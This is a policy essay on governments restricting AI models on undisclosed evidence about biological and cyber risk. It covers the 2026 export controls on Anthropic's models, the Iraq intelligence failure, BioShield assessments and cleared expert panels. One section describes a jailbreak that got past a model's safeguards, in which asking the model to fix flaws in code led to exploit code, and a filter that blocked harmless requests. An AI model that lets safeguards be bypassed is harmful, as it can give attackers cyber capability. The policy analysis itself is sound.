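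Without review, more than half of the announcements that a model is dangerous are false, even though officials catch 90 percent of the dangerous models. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by four to one, so even a moderate rate of false alarms produces many false announcements. Review nearly doubles the chance that an announcement is true. An outsider who thinks the finding is equally likely to have been reviewed or not should put that chance at about 56 percent. If officials announced danger whatever the test showed, the announcement would carry no information, and the chance that the model is dangerous would stay at 20 percent.

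The same is true of reassuring findings. Suppose officials call 95 percent of harmless models safe, but also 60 percent of dangerous ones, perhaps because testers put too little effort into elicitation. An outsider who put the chance of serious uplift at 20 percent would then lower it only to about 14 percent on hearing that a model is safe. If review cut the share of dangerous models called safe to 10 percent, the same statement would lower the outsider's estimate to under 3 percent.

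The illustration requires outsiders to agree on a starting figure and to know how often officials are wrong, which is hard to learn when officials withhold the results. It treats uplift as all or nothing. It gives officials the same error rate for every company, although they may be quicker to see danger in the products of a company they dislike. It also assumes that review stops false alarms without stopping true ones. If a timid reviewer cut the share of dangerous models announced from 90 to 60 percent, an announcement would still have a 75 percent chance of being correct, but officials would fail to announce 80 dangerous models instead of 20.

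What officials should do also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If failing to restrict a dangerous model is four times as bad as restricting a harmless one, officials should act whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 20 percent, so 43 percent is already enough. If the two mistakes are equally bad, they should act above 50 percent, and the review changes the decision. A biological attack could be far worse than a delayed product, which is a real reason to act on weak evidence. But officials could defend almost any restriction by pointing to how bad the disaster could be, so it matters that somebody can check the probability.

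### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models and did not publish its evidence. The reported concern was cyberattacks, and no published account describes it as biological. The episode is relevant here because officials acted on undisclosed evidence.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and was for a small group of trusted organizations that use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*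 (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the most advanced models, including those of other companies. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

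Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to withdraw them voluntarily. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access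 to an AI model.

The two sides described the evidence very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Fable had in one case also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. But it reported that all eight other models it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

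Outside experts mostly sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked officials to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific way of assessing AI risks. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and gave Moussouris the report, which weakens this evidence, but it is still more detailed than anything the government offered in public.

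The Commerce Department did not publicize its order, but Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter left most questions about the evidence unanswered. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied its restriction to foreign nationals in general, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

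*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that White House officials at first insisted that Anthropic guarantee that nobody could get around its safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. After two weeks of talks, officials accepted less. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 approved companies and institutions. Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026). It was not immediately clear what those safeguards were, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (ARY News, 2026), and a lawyer at a free-speech organization complained that nobody knew how officials had picked the recipients. The public therefore could not check the government's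 assurance, just as it had been unable to check the earlier warning.

The department rescinded the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. Lutnick wrote that in return the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. He warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate". Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The commitments and the filter did not settle whether the original finding had justified a shutdown.

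CAISI might have been able to settle it. The center seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but its results had little influence, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that other officials had treated as a national security threat. But Anthropic makes the model, and outsiders cannot check its account against CAISI's findings.

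A biological finding would be harder to contest. Anthropic could obtain the Amazon report, repeat the technique on other models and show outsiders the results in less than three weeks. If the government had run a biological evaluation itself, the questions and transcripts would probably be information hazards, and fewer experts would be able to judge them. The legal tool would suit biological cases well because, according to Just Security, the same export-control statute lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction.

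### Setting the threshold and applying it

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Officials had defined the threshold by reference to the product they were restricting, so another developer could not tell from this how close its own model was. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the requirements for approval "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself", as Lau and colleagues report.

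Executive Order 14409 makes the process more regular but leaves the same agencies in charge of most of it. The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA build the classified benchmark and also set the threshold. The NSA director, who designates the covered models, also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, as a letter published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) notes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asks who will be responsible when three agencies share the job, and notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third. Copying this arrangement for biology would create the same problem.

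Critics object to letting one agency both set a threshold and apply it, because the agency can move the threshold after seeing the score and has little reason to look for evidence that the threshold is wrong. Defenders usually reply that few people outside the agency have the expertise, and that ordinary regulators also do both jobs. The Food and Drug Administration writes standards for new drugs and decides which drugs meet them. But it publishes much of its guidance in advance, and when it rejects a drug, it gives the company reasons and the company can appeal. This lets companies and outside specialists see whether it has changed its standard for one applicant. For AI, Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a version of Londoño's proposal in which officials would publish the rule that determines which models they review but keep the benchmarks classified.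 This would make it harder to single out one company, though outsiders would still have to trust the agency about how a model scored.

The administration had a quarrel with Anthropic, the company it singled out. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In response, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June controls. Transformer reports that people attributed the April removal of CAISI's director, a former Anthropic researcher, partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

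Officials had security concerns, so this does not prove that they acted out of spite. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay. Anthropic had also damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. These concerns suggest that the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. A company cannot rebut a reason that officials have not given it, and disproving the stated reason may not change their minds.

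### Iraq's mobile laboratories

The best-documented failure of secret evidence about biological weapons did not require officials to alter the findings. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons programs. They expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and judged that it had mobile laboratories to make more.

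Nearly all the information about the laboratories came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but American officers could not question him themselves until March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq. The analysts also had a few reports from other people that seemed to confirm his account. The Defense Intelligence Agency had concluded in May 2002 that one of those people was a fabricator, but had not withdrawn his reports.

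The public got a more confident version of the estimate than the officials who could read the original. An unclassified paper published the same month left out many of the analysts' qualifications and a dissent by Air Force intelligence, which did not agree that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological agents. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council about the mobile laboratories and cited an eyewitness. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no such laboratories and no direct evidence that Iraq had planned a new biological weapons program after 1996.

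President George W. Bush appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. It reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. The commissioners concluded that Curveball had invented his story, and that intelligence officials had failed to tell Powell and other policymakers about serious doubts within the agencies. They found no case in which political pressure had made an analyst change a judgment, though they thought analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged skepticism. Their mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence, so the report doesn't clear policymakers of misusing it.

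Something similar could happen with an AI evaluation if several agencies repeated the result of one badly designed test in their own briefings, until it looked as though they had reached it independently. This would be easier to catch, because the analysts had no way to reproduce what Curveball claimed to have seen, whereas a second team can rerun a test if someone gives it the model and the questions.

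### Buying medicines on restricted assessments

Secret biological assessments also influence what the government buys. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the Secretary of Homeland Security assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and decides which agents pose a "material threat" to the US population serious enough to affect national security. The Secretary of Health and Human Services then considers how badly each agent could harm public health and whether the country needs drugs, vaccines or other countermeasures against it. If so, the department can use a special fund to buy them, even before regulators have approved them. A company that makes a drug for a rare disease may have no other customers. Congress originally provided the fund with about $5.6 billion for ten years.

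The government discloses which agents it has listed, including anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. It restricts access to much of the underlying threat assessment, which may describe how an attacker could spread an agent and how many people might die. An outside scientist can therefore argue that the government should spend less on anthrax, but cannot easily show which assumption in the assessment is wrong.

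A determination can have consequences long after officials make it. In 2006, Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff determined that Ebola was a material threat. Eight years later, during the epidemic in West Africa, health officials relied on that determination when they allowed emergency use of Ebola tests that regulators had not yet approved. This benefited the public and is an argument for making such judgments before a crisis, but a mistaken determination could last just as long.

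Mistakes in this system may also attract less opposition than the June controls did, because those controls affected Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose and could run its own tests. When officials exaggerate a biological threat, the company that sells the countermeasure gains, while taxpayers pay for it and people with other diseases get less attention. When officials miss a threat, the potential victims do not know it. A secret finding that AI had made some agent easier to produce could enter such an assessment, and outsiders might see only that the government had added a name to the list.

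The law provides some checks. Two departments must agree before the government buys anything, they must notify Congress of their determinations, and Congress controls the funding. But the second department judges medical consequences and needs, and does not have to redo the first department's analysis of what an attacker could achieve.

### The case for acting on secret evidence

Even Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, so most of the dispute is about how the government should act. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the controls, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for several dangers, including biological weapons.

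Supporters of acting on secret evidence argue first that officials may have to move quickly. If Fable had given attackers a cyber weapon, every hour of public access would have added to the danger, and a public hearing would have taken weeks. A senior White House official described the controls to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that the controls may have reflected a legitimate concern about cybersecurity, but also that they may have been misguided or disproportionate.

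The need for speed can justify an order on Friday evening, but it does not explain why the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern. Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak, but a written explanation of why officials considered it so dangerous would have been easier to check and answer than verbal evidence. Speed is also a weaker reason for keeping the evidence private for the remaining two and a half weeks, when both models were offline or under restriction. The argument from speed does not apply to the other two cases either. Curveball had been giving information since 2000, so intelligence agencies had years to press for access to him. Buying a new vaccine can also take years, which leaves time for someone independent to examine the assessment.

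In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the June episode partly on the lack of a trusted, standardized process for judging such risks. Without one, he argues, officials use blunt tools when a concern comes up. If officials agreed in advance on a threshold and a range of responses, they could have less need to rush and could restrict one risky function of a model without shutting down all of it.

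Supporters also point out that the evidence can be dangerous. This is a serious argument in biology, and the June case supports it to some extent, because a detailed account of a working jailbreak would have let other people copy it. But the argument justifies withholding the evidence from the general public, not from every outsider. Moussouris read the Amazon report and gave a public verdict on it without publishing instructions others could follow. In the Iraq case, the agencies had a good reason to hide Curveball's identity, but leaving the Air Force's dissent and the analysts' doubts out of the public paper protected no one and made the claim look stronger.

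Officials who act on secret evidence still answer to their superiors. Congress can question them and cut their budgets, courts can hear lawsuits, and voters can remove the president. The June controls lasted 18 days, which suggests that some of this pressure works. Transformer reported that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Legislators also demanded answers, and the company Legion LegalTech sued.

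Yet much of the correction came through private bargaining with Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion. A small developer, a university or the publisher of an open-weight model would have had less leverage. Even Anthropic needs the government's goodwill for its next release, which gives it a reason to settle quietly instead of demanding that officials admit a mistake. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would not dare to cross the White House. If so, the outsiders with the best evidence will become less willing to use it.

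Accountability can also come too late. The Silberman–Robb commission reported two years after the invasion of Iraq, and no inquiry could have undone the 1998 strike that destroyed Sudan's Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory. Restrictions on AI models are easier to reverse, so officials can reasonably impose them on weaker evidence if someone reviews that evidence soon afterward. Emergency orders could expire after a few weeks unless a person or panel outside the office that ran the test reviews the result and agrees with it. Releasing a model is harder to reverse, especially if anyone can download it, so a secret finding that the model is safe needs outside review before the release.

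## Expert panels with security clearances

A cleared panel is a group of outside experts with security clearances who examine secret material and report on it. Its members can read the test questions, transcripts and scores that officials will not publish. The public does not see the evidence, but it gets a second opinion from people who did not run the test.

### How a cleared panel works

A US agency can appoint a panel's members itself, as the Department of Health and Human Services does for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that could be misused. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs. An agency can also pay the National Academies, a private institution chartered by Congress to advise the government on science, to choose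 a committee and run a study. Federal law bars agencies from using the Academies' advice if an agency controlled the committee.

The agency that holds the classified information usually sponsors each panel member for a clearance. Candidates fill in a long questionnaire about their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and investigators check the answers. The process can take months. Normally only US citizens are eligible. Even with a clearance, a member can see a particular document only if officials agree that the member needs it for the work. A clearance also does not override a nondisclosure agreement with an AI company.

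How much panel members see depends on the terms of their appointment. The privacy board has a legal right to any executive agency's relevant records, including classified ones. An Academies committee mostly sees what the sponsoring agency chooses to provide.

Before the panel publishes its report, the agency checks it for classified material and may ask the panel to delete a passage, reword it or move it to a classified annex. If an Academies report contains material that the law protects from disclosure, the Academies must still publish an abbreviated version.

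Members can usually publish a dissent, though it goes through the same check as the panel's report. The law requires the privacy board's reports to include minority views. When the board split three to two over a surveillance program in 2023, the two dissenting members published their own statement. Academies committees try to reach consensus, but a member who disagrees can add a dissent to the report.

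### Proposals for AI findings

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a cleared panel on AI biological findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* comes fairly close. It proposes greatly expanding CAISI and having GAO review it after three years, alongside a National Academies study of its scientific and technical rigor. The memo does not say whether the Academies' committee would have clearances or see individual test results. A study of the whole center after three years would also come too late to check a finding that officials are relying on now.

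An older proposal is more specific about what a panel would do. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up an independent senior panel for its assessments of biological terrorism. The panel would guide the department's analysts, review their results and tell government leaders how the work was progressing. CAISI could use a panel like this, but guiding the analysts conflicts with reviewing their results, because reviewers who had helped design a test would later be judging their own advice.

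The White House has chosen a different group of advisers, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). At its first meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report from the council on AI risks, including biosecurity, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The task force also has 120 days to prepare its own report on the risks and the federal government's responsibilities, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Neither the NDTV article nor the Straits Times article says whether the council will see any withheld findings.

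The advisers have conflicts of interest. The first 13 members, whom Trump named in March, include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). Scientific American noted that all but one are technology executives. None is a virologist. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios chair the council. If senior CAISI officials move to the White House as planned, Kratsios could lead a review of work he supervised.

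The council can add members or consult biologists, and its executives may know a lot about their own companies' models. But several of these executives would gain from a reassuring conclusion about AI, or from an alarming one about a competitor. If they vouched for a secret biological finding, outsiders would have little more reason to believe it.

### The 2008 review of the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

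The closest precedent for a cleared panel on AI biological findings is the National Research Council's review of the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a Secret document that DHS completed in 2006. President George W. Bush had ordered the assessment to guide biodefense spending. The contractor, Battelle Memorial Institute, built a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths expected from terrorists using them. DHS commissioned the review from the Council, the Academies' operating arm, and the committee first met in August 2006.

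The committee's interim report in early 2007 drew solely on briefings because, the National Academies said, DHS had not made the assessment available in time. DHS (2008) disputed this in a technical rebuttal, saying it had sent copies to the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, to another member and to the Academies' headquarters at least three months before the interim report came out. The committee later worked from the full assessment, which came with about 1,800 pages of electronic appendices.

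DHS did not brief the committee on its material threat assessments of single agents, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the final report. The risk assessment under review also lacked a complete mathematical model, so DHS had to write one when the committee asked for it.

In its interim report, the committee called the method "adequate but incomplete", but in its final report it said that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. The committee said it had changed its mind after reading the assessment itself. DHS replied that the committee had already heard about most of the supposed faults in the early briefings. If the committee was right, a panel that receives only briefings can approve work that it would reject after reading the documents.

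The model was an event tree, a branching diagram that follows an attack through 17 stages, such as choosing a target, obtaining an agent and escaping detection. It treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, and experts gave each branch a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that attack, and multiplying the result by the expected deaths gives the attack's contribution to the risk. Engineers use the same method to study nuclear reactor accidents.

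The committee's main objection was that terrorists, unlike reactor parts, choose what to do and can respond to defenses. Suppose, as an invented example, that experts give attackers an 80 percent chance of choosing agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 20 percent chance of choosing agent B, which would kill 900. The expected toll is 980. A new vaccine then cuts the deaths from A to 100. If the probabilities stay the same, the expected toll falls by almost three-quarters, to 260. But attackers who know about the vaccine will switch to B and kill 900. The committee wanted analysts to work out the attackers' choices from their goals instead of fixing the probabilities in advance.

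DHS answered that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want. It also argued that the committee's alternative overestimated attackers, because real terrorists can't work out which of many complicated plans would kill the most people. This is a fair criticism of any model that assumes attackers always find the deadliest plan, but it doesn't justify using fixed probabilities to judge a defense that attackers can see. Officials assessing AI could make the same mistake if they estimated the benefit of restricting one AI model without accounting for users who switch to another, and their estimate would be too high.

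The committee also found an error, which anyone can check, in the model's formula for estimating how many attacks terrorists would carry out before someone stopped them. If each further attack succeeds with probability *p*, the expected total, including the first attack, is 1/(1 − *p*). DHS had used 1 + *p*/(1 + *p*)². When *p* is 0.9, the correct total is 10, but the DHS formula gives about 1.25. After the committee pointed this out, the contractor produced a second formula, 1 + *p*/(1 − *p*)², which gives 91 for the same *p*.

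The committee picked 0.9 only as an illustration, so these figures do not show how far the error distorted the real results. DHS said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors in the assessment was genuine and that it had not affected the results. Readers of the public report can confirm that the formulas are wrong, but they would need the classified results to check DHS's claim that the error had no effect.

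DHS divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so the figures added up to 1. The committee objected that this hid how large the risk was. If better detectors cut the deaths from every agent to a third, none of the shares would change. DHS had not disclosed the total, and the committee said nobody could reproduce the results without it. Leaving out the total did not protect a secret, because the results were classified in either form. DHS replied that it had explained the calculation to the committee, and that White House officials wanted a ranking and found it useful.

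The committee said that DHS's models of disease spread were more complicated than the data could support. Parnell and colleagues, who had all served on the committee, wrote that this complexity created an illusion of precision. DHS said that the committee had reviewed the wrong model because it had confused a presentation about plans for 2008 with the 2006 assessment. It also said that some of the criticism closely followed an email from an outside scientist who had attended only part of that presentation. If DHS is right, the committee made a serious mistake despite its access, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the models.

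DHS received the draft in January 2008 for a security check. Under its rules, the staff who had produced the secret material made the first check, so the draft went first to the people it criticized. They used the check to send the Academies a long rebuttal and ask them to reconsider the conclusions. The Academies published the report that September with its main criticisms intact (National Research Council, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, 2008).

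The department then posted the report and its rebuttal on the same web page. There, DHS (2008) promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. It said it had already used several of the interim report's suggestions in its 2008 assessment and would study other ways of modeling terrorists' decisions, but it did not accept that the 2006 assessment was unfit for use. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the 2008 changes would not have altered the committee's judgment.

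This is encouraging evidence for cleared panels. A committee funded by DHS told the department to stop relying on a secret assessment, and the public could read both sides. The weak point was the security check, which someone other than the model's builders should have done.

### A change of mind on bird flu

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity later gave two different answers about publishing the same research. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made viruses with altered H5N1 bird flu genes that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government, which had helped pay for the work, asked the board whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish the papers the teams had submitted.

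In November 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, when members read revised manuscripts and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

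The board said it reversed its position because the revised papers did not seem to contain information that would immediately enable someone to endanger public health, and because knowing the mutations could help scientists watch for dangerous strains in nature. The revised Fouchier paper also made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Because members had access to the papers, they could weigh the exact details in each and treat the two differently, which nobody could have done from press reports.

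But outsiders could not tell how much the classified briefing had mattered. They could read the final papers and the board's reasons, but not the original drafts or the intelligence. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. The National Institutes of Health, which ran the board, rejected this accusation. Outsiders could judge the list of speakers for themselves, but could not check whether the classified briefing was balanced.

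The vote count helped a little, because it showed that a third of the members still opposed publishing Fouchier's work. A panel could make a reversal easier to judge by voting before and after a secret briefing and publishing both counts. If the vote moved from 6–12 to 12–6, the secret material was probably decisive. If it was already 12–6 before the briefing, readers could give more weight to the public reasons.

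### What less access costs

The Academies' 2011 review of the FBI's anthrax science is an example of a review by a panel with less access to information. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who died in 2008, had sent them, based partly on genetic evidence linking the spores to a flask in his laboratory. The committee found that this evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but could not prove it, and that the Justice Department had overstated the strength of the link.

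The committee reviewed only unclassified scientific material and did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. Late in the study, after seeing a draft of the report, the FBI gave the committee more than 600 further pages. The committee also learned of tests on samples from an overseas site, which it thought deserved more study. It could say with confidence that the evidence it had seen was weaker than officials claimed, but not whether stronger evidence existed elsewhere. A panel with partial access to an AI evaluation could likewise expose a badly designed test, but it could not assure the public that a model was safe if a worrying result might be in a file it had not seen.

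The European Union has a standing scientific panel under its AI Act. The European Commission appoints up to 60 experts to it, who must be independent of AI companies and publicly declare their interests. They can send the Commission a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to test a model.

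The European panel can start an inquiry that officials have not requested, but it has no right to see a member state's secret findings because the AI Act does not apply to national security. The Commission decides whether to act on an alert from the panel, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the alert. The panel is therefore better suited to finding dangers that officials have missed than to telling the public whether a secret government claim is true.

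### How a panel can fail

An agency can influence a panel without altering its report by choosing sympathetic members, asking a narrow question or providing only favorable documents. In its rebuttal, DHS complained that over a third of the committee's recommendations concerned the scope of the assessment, although DHS had asked only about the method. A committee that kept to the method would not have asked whether the assessment was useful. For an AI model, an agency might ask a panel whether its staff had scored a test correctly, but not whether the test measured uplift.

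Conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid. Developers pay biologists to write test questions and look for weaknesses in their models, so many of the best-qualified people have worked for the companies whose models they would judge. The Academies bar anyone with a conflict relevant to a committee's work from serving on it, according to a description of their study process reproduced by the EPA (2016). Federal law allows exceptions for unavoidable conflicts if the Academies disclose them. A panel could reduce the risk by letting experts with conflicts explain the technical evidence but not vote.

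Experts can also have a stake in the ideas they propose. DHS pointed out that the 2008 committee's chair wrote an appendix offering his own model as the answer to the assessment's main problems, and that he had been presenting the model at conferences. His stake does not make the criticism of the assessment wrong, but readers should know about it.

Few people understand both virology and AI testing, and requiring clearances leaves even fewer, partly because many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. People who already have clearances often got them by working for the government, but they can still be critical of it. Parnell taught at West Point and another member of the 2008 committee taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, and both criticized DHS harshly. Not every panel member needs to know both subjects, because a virologist can judge whether the tasks resemble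 real obstacles, a statistician can check the uncertainty, and an AI tester can assess the elicitation. The harder problem is that members must trust each other outside their own fields. If the panel has only one virologist, nobody else can catch that person's mistakes.

Finally, officials can remove a panel's members. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats, and no more than three can be held by members of one party. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. One seat was already vacant, so this left the board with one member, short of the quorum of three it needed to start new reviews or issue reports as a board. Two dismissed members sued. A district judge ruled in May that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court put his ruling on hold. The board still had its staff and its legal right to see secret records, but these were of limited use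 without enough members to vote.

A president cannot dismiss members of a National Academies committee, but an agency that sponsors the committee's study can stop funding it. In 2017 the Interior Department told the Academies to stop a study, already under way, of the health effects of surface coal mining. An agency that expected unwelcome findings about a biological evaluation could also halt the review, or not request one at all.

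### What would give a panel's word weight

For AI biological findings, the best arrangement would probably be a standing panel of about a dozen people whom the Academies choose and Congress funds several years ahead. Members would serve fixed, overlapping terms and stay until someone replaced them, so that vacancies alone could not stop the work. It would also need:

- A legal right to see the full record of every biological evaluation, including material that companies had supplied in confidence, and to have some tests repeated. If an agency refused a request, the panel would publish the fact of the refusal.
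- A fast procedure. The 2008 review took 25 months, far longer than the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409. The panel could give a short opinion within two weeks and a fuller one later.
- A security check by officials who had no part in the evaluation, with a deadline. If they missed it, the panel could still publish a short statement in a form agreed in advance, saying whether it had seen the full record, whether the evidence supported the official claim, and how its members had voted.
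- Public dissents, and a duty on the agency to answer the panel's criticisms in public, as DHS did in 2008.

A short public statement from the panel matters most in biology, where a full report may be too dangerous to publish. For example, the panel could write, "We saw all the results, and nine of our twelve members think those results do not support the restriction." The public would learn much more from this than from an official's assurance, and it would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon.

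These features would make the panel slower to set up and more expensive, and companies might object to showing their models to more people. An agency could adopt most of these features voluntarily, but it could also drop them when a review became inconvenient, so Congress would have to write them into law.

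## What legislators can find out

Members of Congress are eligible to see classified material because they hold office, and they need no security clearance, so they could examine a withheld finding without first setting up a panel of experts. In practice, their access depends largely on their committee and party. In 2026, most members who pressed the administration about AI testing were Democrats, then in the minority in both chambers, and they learned little.

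### From letters to subpoenas

A letter is the weakest tool legislators have. Any member can send one, but the Justice Department advised in 2017 that only a chamber, a committee or a committee's chair has the authority to conduct oversight, so officials may ignore everyone else. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 16 October 2026 to complain about unanswered requests, and gave his department until 6 November to respond. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), the department had not produced any documents or formally answered any of her requests in nearly two years.

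An agency may offer a briefing, where members can ask follow-up questions, but its officials decide whether to come and what to bring.

A hearing puts witnesses' answers on record, and lying to Congress is a crime, but the majority party decides whether to hold a hearing. Nineteen House Democrats had to ask Speaker Mike Johnson in August to arrange hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and his office did not respond to questions about the request, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*.

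Witnesses can also reveal little without lying. At a July hearing on science funding, Representative George Whitesides asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, whether anyone in his office played a role in approving individual research grants. Kratsios said he was not personally involved, then that he knew of nobody who was. In a letter to him two weeks later, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) complained that he had talked only about individual grants when the question was about his office's broader influence. They added that, as the minority, they could not compel him to testify. An official asked about a biological evaluation could similarly deny that any "final" assessment had found a model dangerous.

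Congress can also pass a law that requires an agency to report by a set date, whether or not a committee chair is interested, though officials still write the report. The COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023, which passed without an opposing vote, gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to declassify information about possible links between the pandemic and a laboratory in Wuhan. A short public report released about three months later described how the agencies disagreed. It left out the names of laboratory workers who fell ill in autumn 2019, which the Act had also called for.

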